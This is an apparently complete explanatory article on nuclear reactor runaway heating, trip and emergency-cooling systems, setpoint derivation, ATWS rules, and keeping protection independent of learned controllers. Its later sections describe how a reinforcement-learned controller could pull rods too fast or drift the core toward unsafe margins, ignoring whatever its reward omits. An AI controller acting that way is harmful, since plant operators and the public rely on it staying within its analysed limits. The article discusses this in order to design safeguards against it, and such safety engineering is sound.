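# Keeping reactor protection independent of learning controllers in nuclear plants

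## Runaway heating in a reactor and the systems that prevent it

A nuclear power plant turns the heat from splitting uranium atoms into electricity. In common water-cooled designs, the splitting, or fission, happens inside tens of thousands of thin metal tubes packed with uranium oxide. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away, and steam drives a turbine. Two sets of equipment manage that heat. The control system keeps the plant at its desired power, temperature, pressure and water level in normal operation. The protection system may not act for months, but when it detects a dangerous condition, it shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling without waiting for an operator.

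For most of the industry's history, engineers wrote the control system's rules by hand. Researchers are now testing controllers that learn their rules from data or by trial and error. Such a controller may run the plant better than a hand-written one, but it may also do something nobody foresaw, because nobody specified what it should do in each situation. The usual solution is to keep the protection system independent, so that it works whatever the controller does. Judging this solution requires understanding the danger the protection system guards against, which is heat building up faster than the plant can remove it.

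### The runaway condition

"Thermal runaway" is a term borrowed from chemistry, and battery engineers use it in the same sense. In *Incidents in the Chemical Industry Due to Thermal-Runaway Chemical Reactions*, Barton and Nolan reviewed 189 incidents in British industrial reaction vessels between 1962 and 1987, which killed 4 people and injured 82. They write that a runaway begins when a reaction produces more heat than the equipment can remove. The mixture warms, which speeds up the reaction and releases still more heat. Cooling also increases as the mixture gets hotter, but only linearly, while the reaction rate rises exponentially. The causes they list include temperature controllers that failed and automatically shut off the cooling water. *Thermal Runaway*, a book chapter on batteries, describes the same relationship between heating and cooling, but adds that at high temperatures radiation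 removes additional heat in proportion to the fourth power of temperature.

The condition fits in one line:

M dT/dt = G(T) − R(T)

Here T is temperature, t is time, M is the heat needed to warm the system by one degree, G is the rate of heat production and R is the rate of heat removal. The temperature holds steady where G equals R, but whether it stays there depends on how steeply G and R rise with temperature. If a small disturbance warms the system by one degree, the system cools back to where it was if removal rises more than production, and keeps heating if production rises more. A runaway therefore requires production to exceed removal and to grow faster with temperature than removal does. Poorer cooling lowers the removal curve, and if it falls far enough the two curves no longer meet, so a vessel that has run steadily for years can start to run away at its ordinary working temperature.

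This heat-balance argument goes back to the chemist Nikolay Semenov. *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (2012) shows that where material flows through the vessel and the reaction uses it up, temperature can run away in oscillations even when the balance has only one steady state. Comparing the curves is therefore not enough, and the analyst also has to work out how the system changes over time. The same caution applies to nuclear reactors because temperature affects the rate at which their power changes.

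### Power excursions

A power excursion is a rapid, unintended rise in fission power. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, and the chain reaction holds steady when, on average, one of them causes another fission. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from that balance. If each fission leads on average to k further fissions, reactivity is ρ = (k − 1)/k, and positive reactivity makes power rise. The values are small, so engineers express them in pcm, or hundred-thousandths.

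What makes a reactor controllable at all is that some neutrons arrive late. More than 99% of them come out at the instant of fission, and these are the prompt neutrons. The rest, about 0.65% for uranium-235, come from the decay of certain fission fragments, called precursors, mostly seconds to a minute afterwards. The point-kinetics equations describe the result by treating the whole core as a single point. With all the precursors lumped into one group, and with temperature feedback added, they are:

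dn/dt = [(ρ − β)/Λ] n + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ) n − λC

M dT/dt = P₀ (n/n₀) − h (T − T_c)

ρ = ρ_c + α (T − T₀)

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical size in a water-cooled reactor |
|---|---|---|
| n, n₀ | number of neutrons in the core, now and at the starting steady state | |
| C | number of precursors that have yet to release their neutrons | |
| ρ | total reactivity | zero in steady running |
| β | fraction of neutrons that are delayed | 0.0065, or 650 pcm |
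| Λ | average time from one generation of neutrons to the next | 0.00002 to 0.0001 seconds |
| λ | rate at which precursors decay | 0.08 per second |
| P₀ | fission power at the starting steady state | about 3,000 megawatts of heat in a large plant |
| T, T₀ | fuel temperature, now and at the starting steady state | |
| T_c | coolant temperature, here held fixed | about 300 °C |
| M | heat needed to warm the fuel by one degree | |
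| h | heat passed to the coolant per degree of difference | |
| ρ_c | reactivity from outside causes, such as control rods | |
| α | change in reactivity per degree of fuel temperature | −2 to −4 pcm per °C |

Point kinetics is a crude model, since conditions in a large core can be normal at one end and dangerous at the other, but engineers still use it. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the models in a computer replica of Purdue University's research reactor.

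Suppose Λ is 0.0001 seconds and a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, moves out far enough to add 100 pcm. If every neutron were prompt, power would multiply by e (about 2.7) every tenth of a second, and by 22,000 in one second. With the delayed neutrons, and before feedback sets in, power jumps by about 18% and then takes some 70 seconds to multiply by e, which is slow enough for an ordinary controller or a person to handle.

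When ρ reaches β, at 650 pcm, prompt neutrons sustain the chain reaction by themselves and the reactor is prompt critical. Delayed neutrons no longer slow the rise in power. With another 100 pcm, power again grows by a factor of 22,000 a second, too fast for any motor or pump to respond. The same 100 pcm can be minor or catastrophic depending on the state of the core, so the seriousness of a controller's mistake can't be judged from its size alone.

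Past prompt criticality, only feedback from the core itself, the α in the last equation, can act quickly enough. In most power reactors α is negative, because hotter uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting, and hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they readily cause fission. If α is −3 pcm per °C, the 100 pcm added by the rod in the earlier example is cancelled once the fuel has warmed by 33 °C, and power levels off. If the fuel normally runs 300 °C hotter than the coolant, the new power level is about 11% above the old one. Negative feedback also means that cooling adds reactivity, so a pump or valve that sends a sudden rush of cold water into the core can start a power rise, just as a control rod can.

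When α is positive, each degree of warming adds reactivity, which raises power and warms the fuel further. Better cooling only slows this runaway, whereas in a chemical vessel it could prevent one by steepening the removal curve. A steady temperature above T₀ would leave the reactivity above zero, and power keeps growing as long as reactivity is positive. In these equations, any positive α therefore makes the steady state unstable, however large h is, and something other than cooling has to bring the reactivity back down.

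Chernobyl is the standard example of runaway heating in a reactor. In its reactor type, the Soviet RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons and the cooling water mainly absorbed them. When water boiled away, more neutrons remained to cause fission, which produced more heat. On 26 April 1986, the operators of Unit 4 were running a test at low power, where this positive feedback was strongest, with most of the control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite sections displaced water in the lower core and at first added reactivity, which helped set off a power surge. Positive feedback drove power to many times its rated maximum within seconds, and the surge destroyed the reactor.

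### Heat after shutdown

A trip, also called a scram, is the automatic rapid shutdown of the reactor, usually by dropping or driving all the control rods into the core. It ends the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive, and control rods have no effect on their decay. *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (Yoshida, 2021) traces this to the make-up of uranium. Heavy nuclei need proportionally more neutrons than light ones, so when one splits in two, both fragments have too many. They release energy step by step as the surplus neutrons turn into protons. About 800 kinds of nuclei contribute to this heat, with half-lives from fractions of a second to many years.

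The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formula for this decay heat. In the NRC's *Ultimate Heat Sink* (1981) the share of full power that remains t seconds after shutdown, for a reactor that has run for a very long time, is a sum of eleven fading terms:

P/P₀ = (1/200) Σ Aᵢ exp(−aᵢ t)

Each Aᵢ sets the size of one term and each aᵢ sets its rate of decay. For a shorter run, one subtracts the same sum evaluated at t plus the operating time. After 16,000 hours of operation, which the NRC accepts as a representative history, the fission fragments give off about 7% of full power at the moment of shutdown, 1.3% after an hour and a little over 0.4% after a day. Two heavy isotopes that form in the fuel, uranium-239 and neptunium-239, add roughly 0.3% at first and 0.1% after a day. In a plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, the fragments alone give off about 210 megawatts at shutdown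 and 13 megawatts a day later.

These figures are among the more reliable ones in reactor safety, though less certain than the agreement between national standards might suggest. Yoshida puts the starting value at 6.5% and finds the Japanese and American recommendations nearly identical, but notes that both rest on the same measurements and may share the same error. The NRC adds a margin of 20% for roughly the first 15 minutes and 10% after that. It also expects a plant to have enough water to remove the heat for 30 days without resupply, unless the operator can show that more will arrive.

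Decay heat alone does not meet the full runaway condition, since hotter fuel does not decay any faster. The danger is losing the cooling that removes this heat. One hour after shutdown, a core with 100 tonnes of uranium oxide and no cooling would warm by about one degree a second. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling, and decay heat melted the fuel.

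### The fuel surface

Cooling can also fail while plenty of water is present. Water takes heat from a fuel rod most effectively when small bubbles form on the metal and break away, taking the superheated liquid near the surface with them. If the heat flow exceeds a critical value, the bubbles suddenly merge into a film of vapour that insulates the metal from the water. Engineers call this the boiling crisis, or departure from nucleate boiling. *Boiling crisis and non-equilibrium drying transition* (2016) reports that the surface temperature then rises so fast that the heater can melt unless its power is cut, and it attributes the crisis to the spread of a dry patch under a single bubble. The removal curve in the runaway condition turns downward here, because the surface loses less heat as it heats up and dries out. A plant therefore has to keep the heat flow below the critical value at every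 point of the core, and average power does not reliably show whether it does.

The fuel tubes, known as cladding, are made of a zirconium alloy that becomes a source of heat above a certain temperature. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, releasing hydrogen and a good deal of heat. The NRC's *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* (2021) explains that when this reaction gives off more heat than the cladding can pass on, the metal gets hotter, oxygen moves into it faster, and the reaction speeds up further. Accumulating decay heat can therefore lead to thermal runaway, in which heat production rises with temperature.

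The temperature at which runaway heating begins has been disputed. US rules, as published in the eCFR, cap the cladding's calculated peak temperature in a loss-of-coolant accident at 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) and allow oxidation to consume at most 17% of its thickness. In 2009 a petitioner, Mark Leyse, argued that experiments on bundles of rods had run away below that limit and that the NRC should lower it. The NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95* reviews the measurements. In the German CORA tests, which heated small bundles in steam until they failed, the temperature at first rose by about 1 °C a second. The heating sped up above 1,100 °C and generally reached 3 to 4 °C a second near the limit, with a maximum of 8 °C a second. Rates close to 15 °C a second appeared only above the limit. In another test, on full-length rods, the runaway began between 1,371 and 1,427 °C. In a third,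 with cladding at 1,204 °C, adding coolant brought the reaction under control.

The NRC staff found no runaway below the 1,204 °C limit in any of the tests, and the agency refused the petition. The data support the agency on this narrow point, but they also show the reaction adding noticeable heat about 100 °C below the limit. The limit is therefore better understood as a point within a gradual increase in heating than as the edge of a safe region. The NRC's documents differ on the limit's purpose. The staff analysis says it was chosen to prevent runaway oxidation, while the 2021 notice describes protection against runaway as something the limit provides, "although not its intended purpose".

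### Layers of defence

These processes run at very different speeds. A prompt-critical excursion takes a fraction of a second and a boiling crisis perhaps a few seconds, while an uncooled core may take hours to get hot enough for zirconium to burn in steam. Plant designers protect against them with successive layers of defense, each meant to handle what the previous one fails to stop.

The control system is the first layer. It compares measurements with the values the operators want and sends commands to actuators, the devices that carry them out, such as control rod drives, valves and pumps. A conventional controller might move the rods a little further in for every degree the coolant is above its target temperature. When the control system works well, the plant stays far from every limit described above, and the later layers don't need to act.

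The protection system has a much narrower task than holding the plant at a particular power. It compares a handful of measurements with fixed limits. When enough of its redundant sensors show that the plant has crossed a limit, it trips the reactor and, if necessary, starts emergency cooling. US design rules require "abundant" emergency cooling, enough to prevent damage that would block further cooling and to keep the zirconium reaction negligible. The reactor still needs cooling after a trip because decay heat remains, but emergency cooling alone may not remove heat fast enough if the reactor is still at full power.

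The last safeguards are the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world: the ceramic fuel pellets, the cladding around them, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building. They work without anyone having to make a decision, but heat can breach them one after another. Overheated cladding splits, and its zirconium oxidises, producing hydrogen that can explode, as it did at Fukushima.

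This arrangement depends on its layers being independent. If one fault can disable both the control system and the protection system, the plant effectively has one layer, even though its drawings show two. The control system can also do harm without affecting the protection system, because its ordinary commands determine the plant's state when a problem begins and may even cause the problem.

### Learning controllers

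A learning controller turns measurements into commands using a rule developed by fitting to data or by trial and error. Often the rule is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers can train it to imitate recorded operation, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different behaviours, usually in a simulator, and searches for those that score well on a formula called a reward function. This formula might add points for following electricity demand and subtract them for valve wear, but the search doesn't account for anything the designers leave out of it.

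Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that a British safety consultancy prepared for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains why such software is hard to vouch for. It usually lacks a full specification of what it should do, its reasoning is opaque, and tests can cover only some of the situations it may meet. Although a conventional controller can also be badly wrong, an engineer can work out what command its rule gives at any combination of pressure and temperature and compare that with what its designers intended. A learning controller may have no written record of what was intended to use in such a comparison.

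Adelard distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in service. A frozen controller applies the same rule throughout its service, so a test result from March still describes the controller running in June. However, the plant may change as fuel burns up and heat exchangers foul, and a frozen rule does not account for this unless somebody retrains the controller. A controller that keeps learning can adapt to such changes, but its test results describe only the rule it was using when tested. Its makers would have to show that every rule it might arrive at is safe, which Adelard considers likely to be infeasible in most cases. Its report assumes frozen systems unless it specifies otherwise.

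Learned controllers also differ in what their output connects to. Under direct control, the learned rule commands the actuators, for example to withdraw a rod at a certain speed or close a valve by a tenth. In the alternative arrangement, the learned rule only chooses targets, such as 85% power by six o'clock, and a conventional controller works out the movements needed to reach them. A wild output then has to pass through equipment with a known rule and known limits on its speed, which removes some of the worst possibilities, especially sudden ones. This arrangement gives less protection against a bad target, because the conventional controller will move the plant toward it as steadily as toward a good one.

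The Purdue reactor shows how easily one arrangement can become another. It was the first US reactor licensed to operate with fully digital instruments and controls, and Theos and colleagues have linked it to their digital twin, a virtual copy that is kept up to date with the real reactor. The twin combines physical and learned models to forecast what the reactor will do, and it sends back recommended actions. Theos and colleagues want it to forecast far enough ahead to leave time to evaluate each recommendation before anything acts on it. The twin is an adviser as long as a person makes that evaluation, but it would become a direct controller if its recommendations went straight to the rod drives over the same two-way link.

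The central question for each of these designs is whether the plant can stay safe if the controller does the wrong thing. Good controller performance does not answer it, because ten thousand faultless simulator runs are a reason to expect fewer trips but do not show that the trip will work. A controller might pull a rod out at full speed, or it might gradually move the core over a week into a state with so little margin before the boiling crisis that the next pump failure causes damage. How long the protection system has to respond depends on the physics and on how much reactivity or cooling the controller's actuators can add or take away.

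## How automatic protection stops a runaway

To trip a reactor, the protection system has to get the control rods into the core before the fuel overheats. In a pressurised-water reactor, where high pressure keeps the water from boiling, electromagnets hold the rods above the core and release them when the current stops. In a boiling-water reactor, where steam forms in the core, water stored under pressure drives the rods in from below.

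The BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor from GE Hitachi, is a modern example. It turns 870 megawatts of heat into about 300 megawatts of electricity. Its water circulates without pumps because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. The NRC (2026) approved construction of the first American unit, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review.

### From the sensor to the control rods

Suppose a control rod has moved out of a pressurised-water core by mistake and power is climbing. Neutron detectors beside the reactor vessel produce an electric current that rises with power. The plant has four channels, each with its own detector, electronics and power supply, and each compares its reading with a setpoint of, say, 109% of full power. A channel sends a trip signal when its reading exceeds the setpoint. Signals from any two of the four channels open the trip breakers, which are large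 switches in the line that feeds the rod magnets. The magnets then lose current and release the rods, which fall into the core.

Requiring two votes keeps one faulty detector from shutting down the plant. With four channels, two can fail silently without blocking a trip. The table compares common arrangements. Its figures are based on each channel having a 1% chance of failing to vote when it should, independently of the others. If all the channels shared a fault, the last column would be far too optimistic.

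| Votes needed | Silent failures that block a trip | False votes that cause a trip | Chance of missing a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 in 100 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 in 1,000,000 |

The BWRX-300's primary protection system has only three channels, and two must vote to trip the reactor. According to GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025), technicians can bypass one channel at a time for maintenance, and then both of the others must vote. If either failed to vote when needed, the primary system would not trip the reactor. A four-channel plant with one channel bypassed still has two-out-of-three voting. GE Hitachi considers three channels acceptable because the equipment is reliable, plant rules limit the time in bypass, and a separate backup system can also trip the reactor.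 Operators can also set a faulty channel to "trip" instead of bypassing it. One more vote then shuts down the reactor, even if that vote is false.

GE Hitachi aims for this primary system to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, but has not yet shown that the final design meets that target. Using the table's calculation, each channel would have to fail silently less than about once in 170 demands to meet it, even if nothing after the vote ever failed.

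The vote acts on the rods through compressed air. Twenty-nine tanks of pressurised water serve 57 rods, with two rods to each tank except one, which serves a single rod. Air pressure holds a valve on each tank shut against a spring, and two small electric valves keep the air in. When both electric valves lose current, the air escapes, the spring opens the main valve and the water pushes the rods into the core. Because both have to lose current, technicians can test one during operation without moving any rods. To allow for a failed tank, GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 Reactivity Control* (2021) requires the core to stay shut down even when it is cold and the most effective pair of rods sharing a tank is still fully withdrawn.

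### Lost power and unfinished trips

In both kinds of reactor, electricity keeps the rods out. A cut cable or a failed power supply therefore has the same effect as a command to trip. If the rods needed electricity to go in, a power failure could stop the cooling pumps and disable the shutdown at the same time.

The same principle applies to lost information. *Instrumentation and Controls*, the NRC's review of the Clinch River design, explains that each channel treats a loss of communication from another channel as a vote to trip. A channel also trips if its self-tests find a serious fault. If two of the three channels lose power, the reactor trips and its system for removing decay heat starts.

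Not every valve should move to the same position when power fails. The BWRX-300 removes decay heat through isolation condensers, which are heat exchangers in pools of water above the reactor. Each condenser has isolation valves that can shut off a leaking pipe, but closing them also shuts off the cooling. GE Hitachi therefore designed these valves, which are normally open, to stay where they are when power fails. The *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, describes how an interaction that nobody had examined disabled all the isolation condensers at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1. Loss of control power triggered the signal to close their valves, because the designers had treated closing as the safe response.

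Once a trip begins, it also has to finish. As the rods enter the core, power drops, and the reading that caused the trip may fall back below the setpoint. If the command ended then, the rods could stop partway with the original fault still present. The BWRX-300's primary system keeps its command in force until operators reset it by hand. GE Hitachi explains that a momentary signal could leave equipment partly moved and the plant unstable. After a trip, the electric motors that normally position the rods also run up behind them and, together with mechanical latches, keep the rods from dropping back out.

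### Deriving a setpoint

Instruments often can't directly measure the quantity that matters most. For example, no instrument measures how close the hottest part of the fuel is to a boiling crisis, so engineers have to work backwards from that margin to something instruments can measure.

They begin with the safety limit, which is a bound on the condition of the fuel or the coolant system itself. They then simulate accidents to find the latest reading at which a trip could start and still keep the plant within that limit, allowing for everything that happens before the rods take effect. This reading is the analytical limit. The setpoint has to be lower still, in case the instruments read low. For a quantity that is dangerous when it is high:

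S ≤ A − [√(e₁² + e₂² + …) + b]

Here S is the setpoint, A is the analytical limit, each e is an independent random error, and b is any error known to lie in one direction. The random errors are combined under a square root because they are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. For a quantity that is dangerous when low, such as water level, the correction is added to A instead of subtracted.

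In a typical Westinghouse pressurised-water plant, the traditional safety analysis assumes that the neutron trip occurs at 118% of full power, while the plant sets its channels to trip at 109%. Of the nine points between them, two cover errors in the heat measurement used to calibrate the detectors, five cover changes in where the core produces its power, and two cover drift in the electronics. Adding these allowances assumes that every error is at its worst at once. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 5.7 points instead, which would allow a setpoint of about 112%, so the older method leaves about three points of extra margin.

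Engineers can't keep lowering the setpoint to gain margin. GE Hitachi wants trip settings far enough from normal operating levels to avoid needless trips, which interrupt the electricity supply and make the plant rely on its decay-heat cooling.

The BWRX-300 also orders its setpoints so that trips built into the control system act first and the primary protection system rarely has to. The primary system and its backup use the same analytical limits for the quantities they both measure. This simplifies the analysis, and GE Hitachi maintains that it does not reduce safety. But an error in a shared limit would make both systems' setpoints wrong, and using different electronics in the two systems would not correct it.

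### The time budget

The reaction takes time to stop after the setpoint is reached. The figures below are typical allowances for the high-neutron trip in four-loop Westinghouse plants such as Vogtle Units 1 and 2 in Georgia. The dashpot, a narrow section at the bottom of the rod's guide tube, slows the rod before it lands.

| Stage | Time allowed | Total since crossing the setpoint |
|---|---|---|
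| Measuring, voting, opening the breakers and releasing the rods | about 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Rods falling to the dashpot | about 2.7 s | 3.2 s |

A rod absorbs few neutrons in the first part of its fall, because the top of the core usually has fewer of them. Most of its effect comes in the second half, so the rods can reasonably be assumed to take effect about 2.5 seconds after power crosses the setpoint. Other measurements take longer to produce a trip. Typical allowances before the rods start to fall are about one second for low coolant flow, two for pressure and six or more for coolant temperature. The temperature allowance is the longest because the thermometers take time to warm up.

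The power increase during those 2.5 seconds depends on how fast power was already rising. If power multiplies by e every τ seconds, it grows by a factor of exp(2.5/τ) before the rods take hold. In the earlier example of a rod adding 100 pcm, τ is 70 seconds, so power rises by less than 4%. Power rises by 28% if τ is 10 seconds and grows twelvefold if τ is one second. Beyond prompt criticality, where τ can be a tenth of a second, the rods act far too late to limit the first surge.

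The setpoint fixes the power at which the trip begins, but how fast power is rising at that moment depends on what caused the rise. The budget therefore holds only for disturbances no faster than those the safety analysis assumed. A controller that can withdraw rods faster than the analysis assumed could defeat the protection system even if the system worked as designed.

### Which measurements guard against which threats

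No single measurement can detect every cause of core overheating. Neutron flux, the flow of neutrons through a given area, responds fastest to excess reactivity because it doesn't depend on heat reaching the coolant. But it gives little indication that a pump has failed, and it can't show whether water still covers the fuel after shutdown.

| Measurement | Threat it detects |
|---|---|
| High neutron flux | Too much fission power, for instance after a rod withdrawal |
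| Fast rise in neutron flux | An excursion during start-up, while power is still well below the full-power setpoint |
| High coolant temperature | Too little cooling for the power, and an approaching boiling crisis in pressurised water |
| Low coolant flow | Failed pumps or a blockage, before the coolant has had time to warm |
| High reactor pressure | Heat or steam that has nowhere to go |
| Low reactor pressure | A leak, or loss of the pressure that stops water boiling |
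| Low water level | Lost coolant or lost feedwater, the water that replaces steam sent to the turbine |
| High containment pressure | Steam escaping from a broken pipe inside the containment |

High pressure is especially dangerous in a boiling-water reactor because it collapses steam bubbles in the core. The denser water adds reactivity, so power rises while the steam is still trapped. The BWRX-300 acts before the pressure rises if it can detect the cause. Its control-class equipment trips the reactor when the turbine trips or when a main steam valve is less than 90% open. If those trips fail, the primary system responds to the high pressure itself.

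The choice of measurements also depends on the design. The BWRX-300 has no circulation pumps, so it has no trip for a failed pump and uses flow readings mainly to find broken pipes. At full power, its primary system monitors "simulated thermal power", a neutron signal processed to follow the slower flow of heat out of the fuel. GE Hitachi places four detectors at different heights in each measuring string because an average at one height could miss a hot region at another. However, the monitors that stop a rod withdrawal when the fuel nears local limits belong to the control system, and the primary system's trips on average power do not fully replace them.

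### Why cooling has to follow the trip

Emergency cooling is sized for decay heat, not for full power. By the NRC's formula for decay heat, an 870-megawatt core gives off about 60 megawatts at shutdown and about 11 megawatts one hour later. Cooling built for tens of megawatts would make little difference to a reactor still producing hundreds. The cold water could even raise the power.

The BWRX-300's protection system is set to trip the reactor before it starts the isolation condensers. If the water level falls, the reactor trips at one level and the condensers start at a lower one. Rising pressure has one setpoint for the trip and a separate one for each of the three condensers, so they start one by one. To start a condenser, the protection system opens a valve in the pipe that returns condensed water to the reactor. Steam then rises into the condenser, gives up its heat to the pool around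 it and runs back as water. The return valves open when they lose power, so a total loss of electricity starts the cooling as well as the shutdown.

If the turbine's condenser is still available, the plant can use it instead. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards notes that steam bypassing the turbine can carry up to 25% of full power to the condenser. That is more than enough to remove decay heat, but well short of the cooling a reactor needs if its rods have stayed out.

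### When the trip fails

Twice in four days in February 1983, the trip breakers at Salem Unit 1, a pressurised-water reactor in New Jersey, failed to open on an automatic signal. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. Opening either of the plant's two breakers would have dropped the control rods, but the same type of mechanism stuck in both, so more voting channels upstream of the breakers would not have helped.

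The next year the NRC issued a rule on this kind of failure, 10 CFR 50.62. eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* defines an ATWS as an upset expected during a plant's life, followed by failure of the trip. The additions the rule requires depend on the type of plant.

Regulations require every pressurised-water reactor to have equipment, diverse from the trip system, that starts the backup feedwater supply and shuts down the turbine. This keeps water in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor while negative feedback lowers its power. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox, but not those made by Westinghouse, must also have a second, diverse way of cutting power to the rods.

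Boiling-water reactors need a different set of measures:

- a diverse system that releases the air holding the rod valves shut
- automatic shutdown of the circulation pumps, so that more steam collects in the core and reduces reactivity
- injection of a solution of boron, which absorbs neutrons, at a rate equivalent to 86 US gallons (326 litres) a minute in a reactor vessel 6.4 metres wide

Boron injection has to start automatically in newer plants. It is the only one of these measures that can shut down the reactor if the rods themselves jam.

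The rule requires the second rod-insertion system to be independent of the first only from the sensor's output onwards, so both may use the same sensors, and a wrong reading could disable both. The NRC staff had set a goal of no more than one damaging event of this kind per 100,000 reactor-years. Raughley and Lanik reviewed the rule for the NRC in 2003 and concluded that it had reduced the risk. The world's reactors have accumulated only some 20,000 years of operation, so evidence for a figure that low has to come largely from analysis.

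The BWRX-300 goes beyond the rule by giving its backup protection system its own sensors as well as different electronics. The backup can release the rods hydraulically in seconds, or drive them in with electric motors in minutes if the hydraulics fail. The control system can also trip the reactor, so three systems can insert rods, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards counts as significant protection. GE Hitachi requires full independence only for the primary system, not between the backup and the control system, because its safety analysis never relies on those two separately for the same event.

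All three systems can cut the current to the valves that release the rods. Their contacts are wired in series, so opening any contact breaks the circuit and closing another can't restore it. The backup and the control system can therefore start a trip, but neither can block one that the primary system starts.

GE Hitachi initially hoped to omit the boron system that the rule requires. In GE Hitachi's 2021 report, the NRC staff agreed that a low enough calculated risk could support an exemption. By June 2026, the design included a boron system that could keep the reactor shut down when cold, even with every rod withdrawn. Including the system seems better than relying on an exemption, because all three rod-insertion systems depend on the same rods being able to move.

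Regulators elsewhere set different requirements. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) reports general agreement that a diverse backup can cope when a shared fault disables the main system, but no consensus on how different the backup has to be or whether it may use software.

### Protection that needs no signal

Some protection comes from the physics of the core. In the equations of the previous section, if cooling drops by half and α is negative, the fuel warms, reactivity falls below zero, and power declines until it matches the reduced cooling. Because a steady state requires zero reactivity, the model settles at half power with the fuel back at its original temperature. This feedback needs no sensors or moving parts. It also limits a prompt excursion, which happens too fast for the rods to respond in time.

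Feedback does not shut the reactor down, though. If the core cools again, reactivity returns, so rods or boron have to keep it low. Feedback also does not reduce decay heat, and it makes events worse when cold water rushes in or steam bubbles collapse. A large enough excursion can damage the fuel before feedback limits the power.

GE Hitachi also relies on feedback to keep the BWRX-300 stable. It expects small disturbances in power and flow to die away by themselves, so it provides no special system to detect and stop oscillations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepts GE Hitachi's analysis for a construction permit but points out that few boiling-water reactors have run on natural circulation. It wants tests on the first plant to confirm the analysis, especially at start-up and low power.

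Passive cooling relies on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. The BWRX-300's containment cooling is always on and removes more heat as the containment gets hotter. Each of its isolation condensers starts when one valve opens, either on a signal or on loss of power. According to GE Hitachi's analysis, operators don't need to act for 72 hours after the accidents the plant must be able to withstand.

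This cooling also has limits. The plant does not automatically close off breaks narrower than 0.75 inches (19 mm), so it keeps losing water until the condensers lower the reactor's pressure to that of the containment. If a pipe broke between the vessel and its isolation valves, closing the valves would not stop the leak. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, has committed to showing that such a break is sufficiently unlikely and that the core would stay cool if one occurred. It still has to describe how the plant would remove decay heat if all three condensers failed together.

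### Why the logic is fixed and simple

Each vote to trip follows one simple rule, which is to vote if the reading passes the setpoint. An engineer can test this by feeding in a slowly rising signal and noting when the output changes. The same test gives the response time, which goes into the time budget.

Real systems are somewhat more complicated. The BWRX-300's software averages many neutron detectors, leaves out those under maintenance and votes to trip if too few remain. Engineers can still specify what each step should do before they build it, and check the result afterwards. GE Hitachi runs these calculations on separate equipment from communications, so that network traffic can't delay a trip. Self-tests run continuously, and the design allows periodic tests of the whole chain from sensor to actuator. Manual trip switches cut the current without any software.

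A learned function in the same place would have to be deterministic, meaning that the same readings always give the same output. A neural network can meet this requirement only if it is frozen, so that it no longer learns. A frozen network can also realistically have a known response time, since it performs the same number of calculations whatever the readings are.

A network is much harder to test than separate thresholds. Engineers can test ten thresholds with ten slow sweeps, because each reading triggers its vote regardless of the others. A network combines its readings, so engineers have to test combinations. Ten readings with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million tests a second. Mathematical analysis can cover whole ranges of inputs at once for some networks, but it still requires an exact statement of when the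 network should trip the reactor. If engineers can write that statement as a few thresholds, they have little reason to use the network.

A learned function might still detect a dangerous pattern, such as a developing hot spot, before any fixed threshold is crossed. It could be added as another contact in series with the existing ones, able to start a trip but not to prevent one. Its mistakes would cause needless shutdowns, but the fixed logic would keep the same setpoints and response time.

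## Separating the learning controller from the protection system

The protection system can trip the reactor on time only if the controller can't interfere with it. But the two systems draw on the same electrical supply, their cables run through the same building, and one group of operators watches both. They may also read the same sensors and drive the same valves. A fault in the controller could reach the protection system through any of these connections, so engineers use a different barrier for each one.

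Almost all of these barriers are older than learning controllers, but most still work with them. For example, a glass fibre that carries light in one direction works the same way whatever software runs at the far end. The barriers on sensors and operators are weaker because they depend partly on how the controller or the person reacts to bad information.

### The rules on separation

The main American rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Much of the detail is in two industry standards, IEEE 603 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and IEC 60709 from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Many countries base their national rules on SSR-2/1, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) design requirements.

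| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| US Criterion 22 | Natural events, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents must not defeat protection by affecting its redundant channels. Designers must use diversity as far as practical. |
| US Criterion 24 | After any single failure in the control system, or the loss of any single protection component that both systems use, the remaining equipment must still meet every requirement for a protection system. |
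| US Criterion 25 | Protection must keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental rod withdrawal. |
| IEEE 603, clause 5.6 | Credible failures in other systems, and the actions that follow from them, must not stop the safety systems from working. |
| IEEE 603, clause 6.3 | If one event can make the control system cause a dangerous condition and also blind the channels meant to detect it, other equipment that the event does not affect must limit the consequences. |
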